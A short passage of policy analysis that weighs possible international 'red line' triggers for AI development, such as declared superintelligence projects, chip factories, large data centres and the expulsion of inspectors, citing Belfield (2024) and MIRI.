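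A declared project to build human-level AI or superintelligence is the weakest trigger for a red line. The major American AI companies have already said they want to build such systems, so the line would already have been crossed when it was set.

MIRI prefers to act earlier, at chip factories or large data centres, because outsiders can watch them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, and estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power. But Belfield warns that more efficient or widely distributed training would weaken this approach. A data centre's size is also a continuous quantity, and a government that threatened to bomb every large one would be threatening computing that hospitals and banks use.

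Expelling inspectors is the most clear-cut event on the list, but it can happen only after states have agreed to let inspectors in. Even an easily visible event may not prompt a response. Iran had openly restricted inspectors for more than four years before the 2025 bombing.
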